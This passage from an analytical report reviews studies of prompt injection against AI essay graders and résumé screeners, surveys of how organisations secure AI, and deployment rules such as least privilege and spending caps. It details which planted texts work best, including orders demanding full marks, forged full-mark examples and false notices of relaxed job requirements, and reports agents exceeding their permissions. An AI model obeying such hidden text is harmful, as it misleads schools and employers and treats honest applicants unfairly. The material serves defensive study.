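Nobody knows how employers' screeners would have rated the manipulated résumés without the hidden text. Since 2025, several groups have made this kind of comparison in experiments by giving a model the same essay, exam answer or résumé with and without manipulative text. Their results vary widely. In one experiment the text raised scores by about a quarter of a point on a ten-point scale, and in another it succeeded every time.

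### Essays that demand full marks

Wanjura, Shapiro and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School ran about 40,000 grading trials on 144 papers for *This is an Excellent Paper* (2026). Half were student papers in English, biology, psychology and political science, and half were much longer research papers. Each model graded each paper ten times unaltered and ten times in each of six manipulated versions. The manipulated versions contained an instruction to award full marks, written as either one sentence or a long paragraph and placed at the beginning, middle or end of the paper. The rubric had five criteria worth up to two points each, and the researchers anchored the scores towards the middle of the scale to leave room for increases.

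Three leading models of late 2025 (Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro) mostly resisted the planted text, which raised the scores they gave by 2.6 percentage points on average. An increase that small would rarely change a grade. Claude Opus 4.5's scores hardly changed, and GPT-5.2's changed only slightly, even when the researchers turned its reasoning off. But Gemini 3 Pro gave research papers more than 10 percentage points extra when a long paragraph was planted at the beginning or in the middle. The same paragraph had no effect at the end. GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, gave manipulated papers nearly 20 points more on average, and for that model the text worked best at the end. A school that tests its grader with one planted sentence in one position could therefore easily miss the weakness.

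Karjus, Allkivi and colleagues (2026), in *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP*, found a larger effect with GPT-4.1, released in April 2025. Estonia plans to start moving its school-leaving exams to computers in 2027, and the researchers were studying whether language models could help mark the essays. In a side experiment, they added an emphatic sentence demanding the maximum score to the end of 100 ninth-grade essays from a trial exam. GPT-4.1 marked each essay on nine criteria worth three points each. The added sentence raised scores by an average of 6.43 points out of 27, with gains ranging from 2 to 16 points.

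Even then, GPT-4.1 did not fully follow the instruction. Across all the ninth-grade essays, human examiners gave about 16 points on average and GPT-4.1 gave 1.7 more, so an average essay could gain about nine more points. If the 100 essays were typical, the sentence added roughly 70% of those points. GPT-4.1's scores usually differed from the human scores by 2.9 points, and the average gain was more than twice that, well beyond ordinary grading error.

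The Estonian prompt did not warn the model about instructions inside an essay. Karjus and colleagues describe the experiment as a small investigation rather than a systematic analysis. They expect a human marker would probably catch such text, which seems right if the text is visible but not if it is hidden.

### Resistance that nobody notices

When the leading models in the Wharton experiment ignored the order, they almost never mentioned the planted text, doing so in only 1.4% of trials. Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant of them, mentioned it in 0.1%. GPT-5.2 without reasoning and Gemini 3 Pro mentioned it in just under 3%, and GPT-4o mini never did. A model's resistance to manipulation therefore did not predict whether it would report the attempt.

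The long paragraph included a request not to mention it, which may explain a little of the models' silence. They mentioned the paragraph in 0.6% of trials, compared with 2.3% for the single sentence, but 2.3% is still very low. Perhaps the models were just doing the task, since a grader with a five-part rubric has no particular reason to comment on anything else.

A model that ignores planted text without reporting it protects the grade but doesn't discourage the student. If 200 students planted such text, the leading models would mention about three of the attempts, and the other 197 or so would get ordinary marks and comments. With little risk of punishment, students can try again in every assignment, and the attempt may start to work if the school switches to a cheaper model. The school also can't use the number of reported attempts to judge how common they are. Wanjura and colleagues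 recommend having a second model review the transcripts when the stakes are high.

### Short answers and forged examples

The Wharton researchers tested only simple orders and warn that more sophisticated text could have a greater effect. Li, Filippov and colleagues (2026) tested such text in *Important You should give me full credits!*, using 30 questions in artificial intelligence, essay writing, chemistry and earth science, with 100 real student answers to each. They assumed a student who submits once, sees only the final score, and has to use the same manipulative text for every question. Five models graded the answers against a rubric, and the planted text raised the score in 56.9% of cases.

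The researchers compared three kinds of text. For the first, people wrote orders by hand. For the second, another model wrote an order and refined it over several rounds, guided by the scores it earned. The third contained 32 forged examples of graded answers, all with full marks, but no order. The forged examples worked best overall. They imitate the sample answers and marks that real grading prompts often include to show the model how strict to be.

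Claude Sonnet 4.6, released in February 2026, was the most resistant grader. Each kind of order raised fewer than 10% of its scores in all four datasets, but the forged examples raised 40% of them even when the grading prompt warned the model about manipulation.

Automatic refinement did worse than the handwritten orders. Li and colleagues attribute this to the feedback, which was only a number with no explanation of why an attempt failed. This is mildly reassuring, because it suggests that students would have difficulty learning how to fool a grader from their marks alone. But the researchers refined the text only against Gemini 3 Flash before using it on all five models, so some of the poor results may be due to the text not transferring to the other four.

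The 56.9% figure probably overstates the threat, because it counts any rise in score as a success and models' scores vary somewhat from run to run. In one defended condition, 20% of the attacks on the small model Llama 3.1 8B counted as successes, although the average score fell by 4.6% of the scale. The average gain is a better measure of what a student could expect, and it was still large in some cases. Handwritten orders raised Gemini 3 Flash's scores by an average of 32% of the scale, despite a warning in the prompt.

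Li and colleagues tested such warnings first. The warnings changed the scores of honest answers by less than 1%, but attacks still succeeded more than 30% of the time against most graders other than Claude. A warning may work better before the student's answer than after it. In one small model, Qwen3-4B, the researchers measured attention, the weight the network gives to each sentence as it processes the text. A warning before the answer cut attention to a planted order by about 55%, while two warnings placed after the answer cut attention by 28% and 32%. Attention is only an indirect sign of influence on the score, so this result only suggests where to put a warning and needs testing on larger models.

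The other defence was a separate model that inspects each answer before grading. The better of two such filters, PIGuard, caught 94% of the handwritten orders, 88% of the refined ones and 78% of the forged examples. OSS-Guard did slightly better on handwritten orders but caught only 7% of the refined ones and 3% of the forged examples. A school that tested OSS-Guard only on familiar tricks would have missed this weakness. With PIGuard in place, forged examples still raised between 15% and 23% of scores, depending on the grader. This calculation assumes that every flagged answer gets the mark it would have received without the planted text, which in practice requires someone to remove the text or mark the answer by hand.

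Organisations that train their own graders can also train them to resist gaming. *Enhancing Security and Strengthening Defenses in Automated Short-Answer Grading Systems* (Yarmohammadtoosky, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) identifies three ways to game the specialised graders used in medical education. Training the graders on examples of gaming made them significantly harder to fool, especially when several models voted on the mark.

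### Exam answers in ordinary chatbots

Many teachers have no grading system and paste answers into a chatbot. *When AI Is Fooled* (2025), published in Education Sciences, tested this practice with six chatbots at their default settings, up to August 2025. It used 32 real answers from a business exam at Hong Kong Baptist University, marked from 0 to 12. The planted text was a request for either a pass or a grade in the top quarter of the scale.

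When the teacher submitted one answer at a time, the text worked in every case with every chatbot. Requests for a top grade added 3.8 to 5.6 points. The sample was small, so the true failure rate could still be several percent, but the effect was clearly strong. The researchers had adjusted the text in preliminary tests until it worked well. Students could do the same with a free account if they guessed which chatbot their teacher uses.

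When the teacher submitted all the answers in one session, the success rate fell to between 9% and 63% and the average gain to between 0.4 and 2.0 points. For the manipulated answer, this contradicts the paper's conclusion that grading in batches amplifies the distortion. Batches did make the chatbots more lenient in general and their written justifications less coherent. Four of the six chatbots failed nobody in a batch even without planted text, so the researchers couldn't test whether manipulation turned a fail into a pass.

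An attentive teacher could notice the manipulation from the models' justifications, because DeepSeek and Grok sometimes gave the requested grade with a comment that did not support it. The planted text included an instruction to write a matching explanation, which had mixed success in preventing this.

### One boast among ten candidates

An employer with one vacancy has to rank candidates against each other, whereas a grader can give every student full marks. In *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models*, Baxi, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied how this competition affects manipulation. They asked two models, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-4o mini, to rank ten invented résumés for a job in IT support. In the simplest version, all ten candidates had five years of experience. The researchers then added one sentence to some of the résumés that gave no new qualifications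 and either praised the candidate in general terms or told the model to rank the candidate above everyone else.

Suppose the sentence works perfectly, so that every résumé with it ranks above every résumé without it. Ten equal candidates start with an average rank of 5.5. If one of them uses the sentence, that candidate comes first and gains 4.5 places on average. If five use it, they share ranks one to five, for an average rank of 3 and a gain of 2.5 places. In general, when k of the ten use it, each user gains on average

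(10 − k) / 2

places compared with a contest in which nobody does. The gain is down to one place when eight use it, and to nothing when all ten do.

| Candidates using the sentence | Average rank of users | Average rank of the others |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 5.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 6 |
| 5 | 3 | 8 |
| 8 | 4.5 | 9.5 |
| 10 | 5.5 | – |

DeepSeek-V3.2 came close to this limit. When only one résumé in the pool carried the added sentence, praise raised it by 4.2 places on average and the order raised it by 4.1. Praise had much less effect on GPT-4o mini, improving the candidate's rank in only 7% of rounds, but the order improved it in 60%, with an average gain of 2.4 places. The gains shrank as more résumés carried the sentence, and with DeepSeek they had almost vanished once eight or more of the ten had it.

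Baxi and colleagues describe this as the benefit of manipulation collapsing when it becomes widespread. That is true against their baseline, in which nobody manipulates, but an individual applicant has to decide given what rivals are already doing. If five rivals already use a sentence that works perfectly, a candidate who abstains has an average rank of 8, and one who joins them has an average rank of 3.5. Joining gains 4.5 places, the same as the first user gained. Applicants would therefore still face pressure to manipulate even after widespread use had removed the reward.

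In the experiment, the gains faded somewhat sooner than this arithmetic predicts, so the sentence may also have become less effective as more résumés repeated it. That would weaken the pressure on other candidates to add it. The researchers could have settled the question by studying what happened to candidates without the sentence, but they did not.

For now, most users who try to manipulate these tools probably face few rivals doing the same. If about 1% of résumés contain hidden text, as at hireEZ, a candidate who uses it against nine rivals has a 91% chance of being the only one who does.

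Differences in experience limited manipulation less than the paper's summary suggests. In a second set of contests, five candidates had ten years of experience and five had five years. With DeepSeek, the average gain from praise roughly halved, to 2.2 places. Candidates who used the order still gained 4.2 places on average, and the less experienced ones gained 6.5. The average rank of those five weaker candidates could not have been worse than 8 without the order, so with it they averaged 1.5 or better. A weaker candidate who used the order therefore normally outranked stronger ones, whereas Baxi and colleagues write that this can happen "occasionally". With GPT-4o mini, the less experienced candidates moved up only 2.6 places.

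These résumés shared one template, and experience was almost the only thing that could differ. Real applicants differ in many ways, so a model has more reasons to prefer one over another, and a sentence of praise would probably affect its choice less.

### Invented jobs and rewritten requirements

In *AI Security Beyond Core Domains*, Mu, Liu and colleagues (2025) paired 150 candidates with jobs, using real LinkedIn profiles and job advertisements. They asked nine models, in twelve configurations, to rate each pair as no match, a potential match or a strong match. They then added one of four kinds of text to the profile: an order to the model, a list of keywords from the advertisement, an invented job, or a false notice that the employer had relaxed its requirements. They counted an attack as successful if the rating rose.

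The false notice was the most effective in nine of the twelve configurations. With GPT-4o mini it raised 97.5% of ratings, while keywords raised 6.6%. Keywords were weak in ten configurations, raising between 7% and 23% of ratings. Real applicants most often hide lists of skills, so the most common trick may also be one of the least useful. Invented jobs beat keywords in every configuration and beat orders in ten of the twelve. The model may give a list of skills less weight for the same reason a recruiter would, which is that the list doesn't show that anyone has used them.

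The manipulation also got the models to accept candidates who were not borderline. Three people with software hiring experience rated 61 of the pairs, and all three rejected the same 19. In this small sample, the models also rejected nearly all the candidates without manipulation, but accepted 42% of them with it, averaged over models and methods.

The amount of reasoning made a large difference. GPT-5 mini, from August 2025, raised its rating in about 95% of manipulated cases at its minimal reasoning setting and in about 21% at its high setting. The full GPT-5 did so in 91% at minimal reasoning. Mu and colleagues suggest that OpenAI's approach to safety training may have made the GPT-5 models easier to steer. Training can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-5 mini had the same training at both settings. An employer that turns reasoning down to save money may also lose much of its protection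 against manipulation.

The simplest defence tested was a rule in the prompt telling the model to reject anyone who tried to cheat. With GPT-4o mini, it cut the success rate of invented jobs from 40% to about 1%. That result probably overstates how well the defence works, because the model received the hidden text along with the formatting code that hid it, and some of the text was labelled as hidden. Software that extracts text from a real PDF discards most of that code, so the invented job looks like an ordinary one.

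The researchers also gave a small open-weight model extra training to recognise instructions that did not belong in the material. They used general conversations for this, not résumés. On that model the cost of each defence was severe:

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Unmanipulated candidates accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42% | 46% |
| Rule in the prompt | 32% | 34% |
| Extra training | 27% | 36% |
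| Both | 16% | 27% |

Suppose 1,000 people apply and 1% of them manipulate their résumés. Using both defences would stop two or three successful manipulations and reject about 190 honest applicants whom the model would otherwise have passed. Some of those 190 may have deserved rejection, but a sensible employer would check before accepting that trade-off. By contrast, the warnings Li and colleagues added to their grading prompts barely affected honest students. One likely reason for the difference is that the résumé rule told the model to punish suspected cheating, so it rejected applicants it wrongly flagged.

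Even without manipulation, the models disagreed widely. Three of them rated 463 pairs and gave the same rating in only 21% of cases. One accepted 80% of candidates and another 20%. The employer's choice of model may affect an honest applicant more than a rival's hidden text does.

### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement between the experiments comes from their models, which range from GPT-4 to Claude Sonnet 4.6.

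| Experiment | Models, by release | What the model produced | Warning in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wanjura and colleagues | 2024: GPT-4o mini. Late 2025: Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 | Score out of 10 | None reported |
| Karjus and colleagues | April 2025: GPT-4.1 | Nine scores out of 3 | No |
| Li and colleagues | 2024: Llama 3.1 8B. 2025: Qwen3-4B, GPT-5 mini, Gemini 3 Flash. February 2026: Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Rubric score | With and without |
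| *When AI Is Fooled* | 2023–24: GPT-4 (in Copilot), GPT-4o, DeepSeek V3. 2025: Grok 3, Gemini 2.5 Flash. Also Perplexity | Grade out of 12 | No |
| Baxi and colleagues | 2024: GPT-4o mini. Late 2025: DeepSeek-V3.2 | Ranking of ten | No |
| Mu and colleagues | 2024: Llama 3.1 8B, GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku. 2025: a DeepSeek-R1 distillation, Qwen3 8B, Gemini 2.5 Flash, gpt-oss-120b, GPT-5 mini, GPT-5 | One of three ratings | With and without |

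None of these is still its developer's leading model, so the success rates are out of date as estimates for the best models of late 2026. They may still describe tools in use, because a vendor that processes millions of documents has a reason to keep a small, cheap model. Newer models generally resist blunt orders better, which the Wharton experiment shows most clearly because every model there graded the same papers. But recent models can still be manipulated. DeepSeek-V3.2 came out at about the same time as Claude Opus 4.5, and a single sentence of praise moved its candidate almost to the top.

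An attack's success depends as much on the kind of text as on the model. Developers' training against outside orders seems to work quite well on text that looks like an order, but it offers less protection against false evidence. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ignored most orders but accepted many of the forged examples, and most models in the résumé study accepted the notice about relaxed requirements. This weakness has lasted into late 2026. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (November 2026) compares models that judge the quality of answers, including GPT-5.6 and a version of Claude Opus that reasons before it decides. Adding fake citations to an answer, with no other edits, changed about 30% of the verdicts of every generative model in the comparison. That figure includes changes both for and against the answer with the citations.

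Longer blunt orders worked better than shorter ones. In the Wharton experiment, a paragraph-long order had more than twice the effect of a one-sentence order on the leading models, and up to six times the effect on GPT-4o mini.

The effect of a small bias depends on the form of the output. A quarter of a point on a ten-point scale would rarely change a student's grade, but it would be enough to put one of ten equally qualified candidates first. In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) compared six ways of asking four language models to assess 210 résumés for 14 jobs. Numerical scores generally reflected differences in qualifications better than pass or fail judgments. When the models compared two candidates directly, the order of the résumés significantly changed which one they chose. An employer that relies on rankings therefore adds some arbitrariness even if no applicant tries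 to manipulate the model.

Roy and colleagues also found the largest benefit from a protected prompt, which clearly separated the résumé from the instructions and stated who had authority to change the rules. It reduced compliance with requests inside the résumé from about 96% to below 6%. At hireEZ's rate of roughly one in 1,400, about 71 of 100,000 résumés would contain an explicit order. If the results carried over, about 69 of those orders would succeed without the protection and about four with it. The benefit varied between models and does not extend to false claims, which contain no request.

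### What real products add

Except for the chatbots that teachers might use directly, these experiments tested models in set-ups that the researchers built. Commercial products put more software around the model, which can make manipulation harder or easier. For example, when software sorts résumés into fields, hidden text that lists skills tends to work better than hidden text that gives the model instructions. In most of the experiments, the researchers put the planted text directly into the model's input, so it always reached the model.

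An employer can also remove hidden text before the model sees it. The first stage of *ResumeShield* keeps only what a browser would display, which removes hidden skills as well as hidden orders. In the tool's own evaluation, the full defence stopped every attack in a set of 104 synthetic documents. That is weak evidence about real screeners, because the "model" in the test was a simple program that follows any order it recognises outside a marked block, so marking the block was bound to work. But all the text that escaped detection was visible on the page, which is a problem for manipulators because a recruiter could read it.

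Human review could stop some manipulation that the model misses. According to Kingery, people make all of hireEZ's final screening decisions. If hidden text earns a résumé a high rating but a recruiter opens it and finds no relevant experience, the recruiter will probably reject it. Manipulation should therefore help most when a candidate is nearly good enough and only has to get past the first cut.

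Roy and colleagues cite an experiment in which a language model's biased recommendations changed human reviewers' decisions. Reviewers who read only the shortlist also can't notice a candidate whom a manipulated résumé pushed off it. An employer could estimate how often this happens by having recruiters read a random sample of rejected applications without seeing the scores.

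## Surveys of how operators secure their systems

The most representative figures on the precautions taken by organisations that deploy AI come from the UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026). It found that 31% of businesses were using, adopting or considering AI tools. Of those businesses, 24% had specific practices to manage the security risks, and 31% had none and no plans to introduce any.

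### Small firms and large ones

The research company Ipsos questioned 2,112 randomly sampled businesses between August and December 2025, mostly by telephone. It weighted the answers to match the UK's businesses, 81% of which have fewer than ten employees, so the overall figures mostly describe very small firms.

| Business size (employees) | Had adopted some AI tools | Had AI security practices, among those using or considering AI | Had reviewed risks from immediate suppliers |
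|---|---|---|---|
| Micro (under 10) | – | – | 12% |
| Small (10 to 49) | – | – | 22% |
| Medium (50 to 249) | 39% | – | 30% |
| Large (250 or more) | 45% | 66% | 48% |
| All | 21% | 24% | 15% |

A dash marks a figure missing from the survey's written reports. The 66% for large businesses could easily be off by ten points, because Ipsos surveyed only 155 of them and asked this question only of those using or considering AI.

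The 24% figure probably understates the share of businesses using AI that take precautions, because its base includes businesses that were only considering AI and had nothing yet to secure. Even if every business with security practices were already using AI, only 35% of AI users would have them.

Another 38% had no practices but might introduce some within a year. The main report describes these businesses as planning to do so, but the answer they chose, printed in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's technical report, was only that they "may". That year is now nearly over. If they all introduced practices, the share with practices would have risen to 62%.

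The survey counts AI used for any task, so a builder who drafts letters with ChatGPT counts the same as a shop whose assistant issues refunds, even though customers cannot type anything into the builder's account. One small business told the interviewers that its only AI was a "very restricted" chatbot on its website. Those restrictions may protect the business better than a written policy would, but its representative may not have considered them a security practice.

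### Why the World Economic Forum's figure is higher

Operators look much better prepared in the World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* (2026). In its survey, 64% of organisations assessed the security of AI tools before deploying them, up from 37% a year earlier. Of all the organisations surveyed, about 40% did so periodically and 24% only once. A single assessment can miss a fault that appears later, like the one DPD blamed on a system update.

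The difference from the UK's 24% is probably mostly due to who answered. The World Economic Forum surveyed 804 people in 92 countries, about two-thirds of whom were chief executives, chief information security officers or other senior executives. A company that employs a chief information security officer already takes security more seriously than most. The Forum also counts employers with up to 1,000 staff as small, while a UK business counts as large from 250. The gap disappears among large UK businesses, 66% of which report AI security practices.

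The questions also differed. The World Economic Forum asked whether organisations had a process "to assess the security of AI tools before deploying them", while Ipsos asked about specific practices for managing the risks of using AI. A company that reviews each new tool but has no rules for using it might answer yes to the Forum and no to Ipsos. Neither question sets a standard for the work involved, so an assessment could be anything from sending the vendor a questionnaire to spending a month trying to break the tool.

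The rise from 37% to 64% is too large to be sampling error, but the two figures come from different groups of people. The Forum's report from the year before, *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2025* (2025), had only 321 qualified respondents. More organisations probably assess their tools now, though the change in respondents may account for some of the 27-point rise.

### Managers and technicians disagree

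Executives may also have too favourable a view of their own organisations. *From Data Theft to Security Control Doubts*, an article in Security Management, the magazine of the security professionals' association ASIS, reports on a survey that asked whether respondents' organisations had tools or processes to respond to misuse that leads to data leakage and prompt injection. Among "C-level" respondents, 65% said yes, compared with 35% of staff.

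The Ponemon Institute, not ASIS, ran this survey. The figures come from its report *Managing Risks and Optimizing the Value of AI, GenAI & Agentic AI* (2026), sponsored by OpenText, which sells security software. Ponemon counted everyone from supervisors upwards as C-level. This group made up 56% of the 1,878 respondents, but only 6% of respondents were executives or vice-presidents, so the 65% is mainly the view of middle managers. Only half of the "staff" group were staff or technicians, and the rest were mostly administrators and consultants.

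Security Management describes the two groups as working in the same organisations. Ponemon's account of its method doesn't mention matching the groups by organisation, so some of the gap may reflect differences between organisations.

A gap of 30 points still deserves some weight. Among staff, 58% answered no and only 7% were unsure, so they were not simply uninformed. A response process is unlikely to work in an emergency if the people who would have to carry it out don't know it exists. The gap is also a reason to doubt the Forum's 64%, because most of its respondents were executives.

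The question covers all "AI-generated or AI-assisted threats", not just prompt injection, so a company prepared only for phishing emails written by AI could correctly answer yes. Another of Ponemon's questions is more useful. Half of the organisations that had deployed generative AI took steps to reduce its security risks, and 40% of those continuously evaluated their models' vulnerability to adversarial attacks, meaning inputs designed to make a model fail. That is only one deployer in five, in a sample where more than half the respondents worked for organisations with over 5,000 employees. Some of the rest may have tested once before launch, which the question did not cover.

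### High incident rates in vendors' surveys

Surveys that security companies pay for often report very high rates of AI incidents. The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit industry body, published two such surveys four days apart in April 2026. In *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026), 47% of respondents had a security incident involving an AI agent in the past year, compared with 65% in *Autonomous but Not Controlled* (2026). Zenity paid for the first and helped write its questions, and Token Security commissioned the second. Both companies sell products for controlling AI agents.

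The first survey had 445 respondents, so chance alone could move its figure by about five points. Most of the 18-point difference must come from who answered or what they counted as an incident.

The breach rate in the UK survey depends heavily on whether phishing counts. Some 43% of businesses had identified a breach or attack in the past year, but only 21% had identified one other than phishing. The median business put the cost of its most disruptive breach or attack at £0, and 95% put it at £4,000 or less.

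Keeper Security, which sells access-management software, commissioned a survey of 1,460 education administrators in the US and UK, and 41% reported an AI-related cyber incident. These incidents included phishing campaigns and misinformation, according to BetaNews' *41 percent of schools suffer AI-related cyber incidents*. A consumer privacy advocate quoted in TechNewsWorld's *41% of Schools Report AI Cyber Incidents* (2025) found the figure unsurprising because it included them. Only 11% reported any disruption, according to a University of Michigan summary. None of these figures measures how often students manipulate a school's AI.

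The Zenity survey's headline finding was that AI agents had exceeded their intended permissions at 53% of organisations, but an agent can do that by mistake, without anyone manipulating it. Zenity's chief executive, Ben Kliger, called such violations "routine for 9 in 10 organizations". He seems to have counted every organisation except the 8% that said their agents never exceeded their permissions. That would include the 39% in neither group, some of which may not have known.

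OpenText announced the Ponemon results under the headline *Enterprises Rush into GenAI Without Security Foundations* (2026), although half of the organisations using generative AI were taking steps to secure it. A sponsor's interest affects the choice of survey questions and which answers are publicised, but it doesn't make the data false.

Selection can distort the results even if everyone answers honestly. Suppose one company in ten has had an incident, and those companies are five times as likely as the others to answer a survey about incidents. Then 36% of the answers will report one. Ponemon got usable answers from only about 3% of the people it approached, so this effect could be large. The bias can also run the other way. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology suspects that organisations with serious incidents may avoid its survey, so we can't correct a vendor's figure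 simply by lowering it.

Comparing answers within one survey is somewhat safer, because the same people gave them. In the Token Security survey, 68% were highly confident that they could see all their agents, yet 82% had discovered unknown agents in the past year. At least half of the respondents therefore gave both answers. Some may have become confident because they had just found the missing agents, but others were probably overconfident.

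### Schools and employers that buy their tools

UK schools appear better prepared than businesses, according to the education findings that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published separately.

| Institutions | Had adopted some AI tools | Had AI security practices, among those using or considering AI | Had reviewed risks from immediate suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary schools | 53% | 56% | 42% |
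| Secondary schools | 53% | 59% | 47% |
| Further education colleges | 82% | 66% | 48% |
| Universities | 63% | 49% | 80% |

The figures for colleges and universities are rough, because only 33 colleges and 49 universities took part.

In the interviews, however, these practices were mostly informal rules for staff about personal information, accuracy and copyright. Such rules are sensible, but they do not stop an instruction hidden in a student's work from raising the mark. The survey included no questions about grading tools. Schools mostly described using AI to plan lessons, and one used it to check whether students had written their coursework with AI. Universities acknowledged that staff used AI informally, more than the IT department could monitor. A review of purchased software would therefore miss a lecturer who pastes essays into a personal chatbot account.

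Most schools consider security when they buy software, but many check little afterwards. Just over half of primary and secondary schools said that security played a large part in their purchases, compared with 22% of businesses. But 21% of primary schools were not very concerned about it, because they bought from large or established companies. An interviewee at one university was 75% confident in its suppliers' security and said, "There's no check, we just ask them." Another university vetted new suppliers extensively but was worse at keeping track of them later.

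Employers check their suppliers even less. Only 15% of UK businesses, and fewer than half of large ones, had formally reviewed the security risks from their immediate suppliers. Businesses may also adopt software they know has a weakness. An interviewee at a medium-sized wholesale or retail business had pointed out that its new customer-management software did not support multi-factor authentication, but the business adopted it anyway.

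Some employers, including 41% of large businesses, require their suppliers to hold a security certificate. The government-backed Cyber Essentials certificate covers firewalls, secure settings, access rights, malware protection and software updates. A vendor could meet all those requirements and still sell a résumé screener that follows instructions hidden in a résumé.

A supplier review may establish that the vendor keeps applicants' data safe, but it does not test whether applicants can manipulate the screener. To find that out, the employer or an independent tester would have to compare the screener's scores for applications with and without hidden text. Neither Ipsos nor Ponemon asked who runs such tests on hiring or grading tools, or what vendors disclose about their own tests.

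Many buyers would also have trouble judging a vendor's test results. Ponemon asked organisations to choose their three main challenges in deploying AI-based security products, and 32% said they lacked the expertise to check vendors' claims. In the questionnaire, this question was meant only for organisations that described their use of AI as mature. Less experienced organisations, and those buying a hiring tool without any security staff, would probably find such claims harder to check.

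### How poorly prepared operators are

The surveys address only one of the three claims behind the view that users outmatch operators, the claim that operators are poorly prepared. The evidence is fairly good that most small UK businesses using AI lack specific precautions. The evidence is weaker for large organisations, about a third of which seem to have none. Both findings rest on interviews from the second half of 2025, and practices may have improved since. The findings also don't account for how much each business has at stake, so some of those without precautions may be spending sensibly.

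Having a process is also a poor measure of security. Meta would presumably have answered yes to nearly all these questions in spring 2026, while its assistant was giving strangers access to Instagram accounts. A small shop whose chatbot can only give opening hours might answer no and still face little risk.

None of the surveys compares users' skill at manipulating assistants with operators' skill at defending them. The respondents are all operators, and the questions cover whether a process exists rather than whether it withstands an attack. A fair comparison would need a random sample of deployed assistants, the operators' permission for ordinary customers to try to manipulate them, and a published count of all failed attempts.

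## Deployment rules: what the assistant may do and what is checked outside it

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025) reported that determined testing had defeated most of 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Filters and stronger instructions still make manipulation rarer, but an operator should expect some attempts to succeed and limit in advance what a successful one can do.

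### What filters can do

Suppose a customer sends 200 messages, each with a 0.5% chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is 63%. A filter that stops four out of five of the messages that would have worked cuts this to 18%. That is a large improvement, but persistent customers will still sometimes succeed.

Filters do worst against attempts that look like ordinary conversation, such as the kettle buyer's claim of a manager's approval. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) compares detecting such attempts to detecting a lie, often without the necessary context. David C also warns against lists of forbidden phrases, because an attacker can reword a request in endless ways. Nolan (2025) reports in *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas* that OpenAI expects some attacks on AI browsers to remain possible.

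*TACT-Bench* (Hashemi Rad, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested added defences in a simulated shop. Simulated customers pressed the assistant for something its written policy explicitly forbade, and changed their approach when it refused. Two added defences reduced failures by only 8 to 9%, averaged over six models. The failure count includes cases where the assistant resisted the manipulation but then failed to complete a legitimate request from the same customer, so some of the failures would have cost a real shop nothing. The defences also did not consistently improve a combined score for refusing manipulators and serving honest customers.

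Ordinary code is a better safeguard than the model itself when what it must block can be specified exactly. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine defensive set-ups against an automated attacker that tried to extract planted secrets, adapting over hundreds of rounds. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. When a program checked each reply before the user saw it, nothing leaked in 15,000 attacks. But the program could recognise the secrets because it had them on file. It couldn't identify an undeserved refund in the same way, because somebody has to check the order to know whether the refund is deserved.

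### Official guidance

David C advises operators to assume that anyone who manipulates an assistant gains direct access to all its tools, and therefore to constrain those tools with safeguards in ordinary code. He also cites a rule from an exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that while a model processes text from someone, it should have only that person's privileges. A shop's assistant could then do only what the customer can already do on the website. He concludes that if the remaining risk is intolerable, the task may not suit a language model.

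He bases his steps on a baseline from ETSI, a European standards organisation. ETSI first published it in April 2025 as TS 104 223, with 13 principles, and adopted a revised version as a European Standard that December. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) requires operators to give an AI system only the permissions it needs on other systems, and to test it before deployment. It recommends, but does not require, independent testers. An operator that relies on human oversight to control a risk must also build technical measures to support that oversight and verify them. The standard sets no figures, so a shop would have to decide for itself whether its refund limit should be £50 or £500.

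OWASP, a non-profit foundation known for its lists of software security risks, calls the underlying problem excessive agency. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* traces it to three causes:

- Excessive functionality, such as a tool for reading email that can also send it.
- Excessive permissions, such as one powerful account that opens every customer's records.
- Excessive autonomy, meaning that nothing independently checks a high-impact action before it happens.

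OWASP advises giving the model fewer tools, with fewer functions and narrower permissions. It also recommends that the system carrying out an action check whether each request is allowed, instead of leaving that decision to the model.

OWASP moved excessive agency from sixth to third place in its 2026 list and kept prompt injection first. Based on recorded incidents alone, prompt injection would not have made the top ten, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. OWASP says this is because security teams work hard to prevent it. That may be partly true, but operators may also miss many cases, or the threat may be smaller than practitioners think. Limiting the assistant's tools makes sense in any of these cases, because it also limits the damage from mistakes the model makes without being manipulated.

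| Rule | Example in a shop | Failure it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | The assistant can open only the logged-in customer's orders | A customer talks it into changing a stranger's order |
| Checks in ordinary code | The payment system compares the purchase date with today's date | Persuasion or a model error produces a refund against the rules |
| Proof of identity before account changes | The system sends a code to the phone number already on file | A stranger takes over an account, as happened on Instagram |
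| Spending cap | £50 per customer per month | A trick that works once, or repeatedly, causes a large loss |
| Human approval for irreversible acts | A member of staff confirms the deletion of an account | The assistant does damage that nobody can undo |
| No use where the remaining risk is intolerable | Staff handle customers who have lost both their phone and their mailbox | The shop accepts a risk that no available control reduces enough |

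These rules guard against different failures. A customer who lies about their own order can still prove their identity, and a spending cap doesn't prevent account takeovers.

### One refund assistant, three designs

Suppose a shop sells goods for up to £500. It refunds anything a customer reports as faulty within thirty days and doesn't ask for the item back. Each month ten hostile customers try to get a refund they are not entitled to, and each has a 63% chance of success. They ask for as much as the assistant can pay and stop after one refund.

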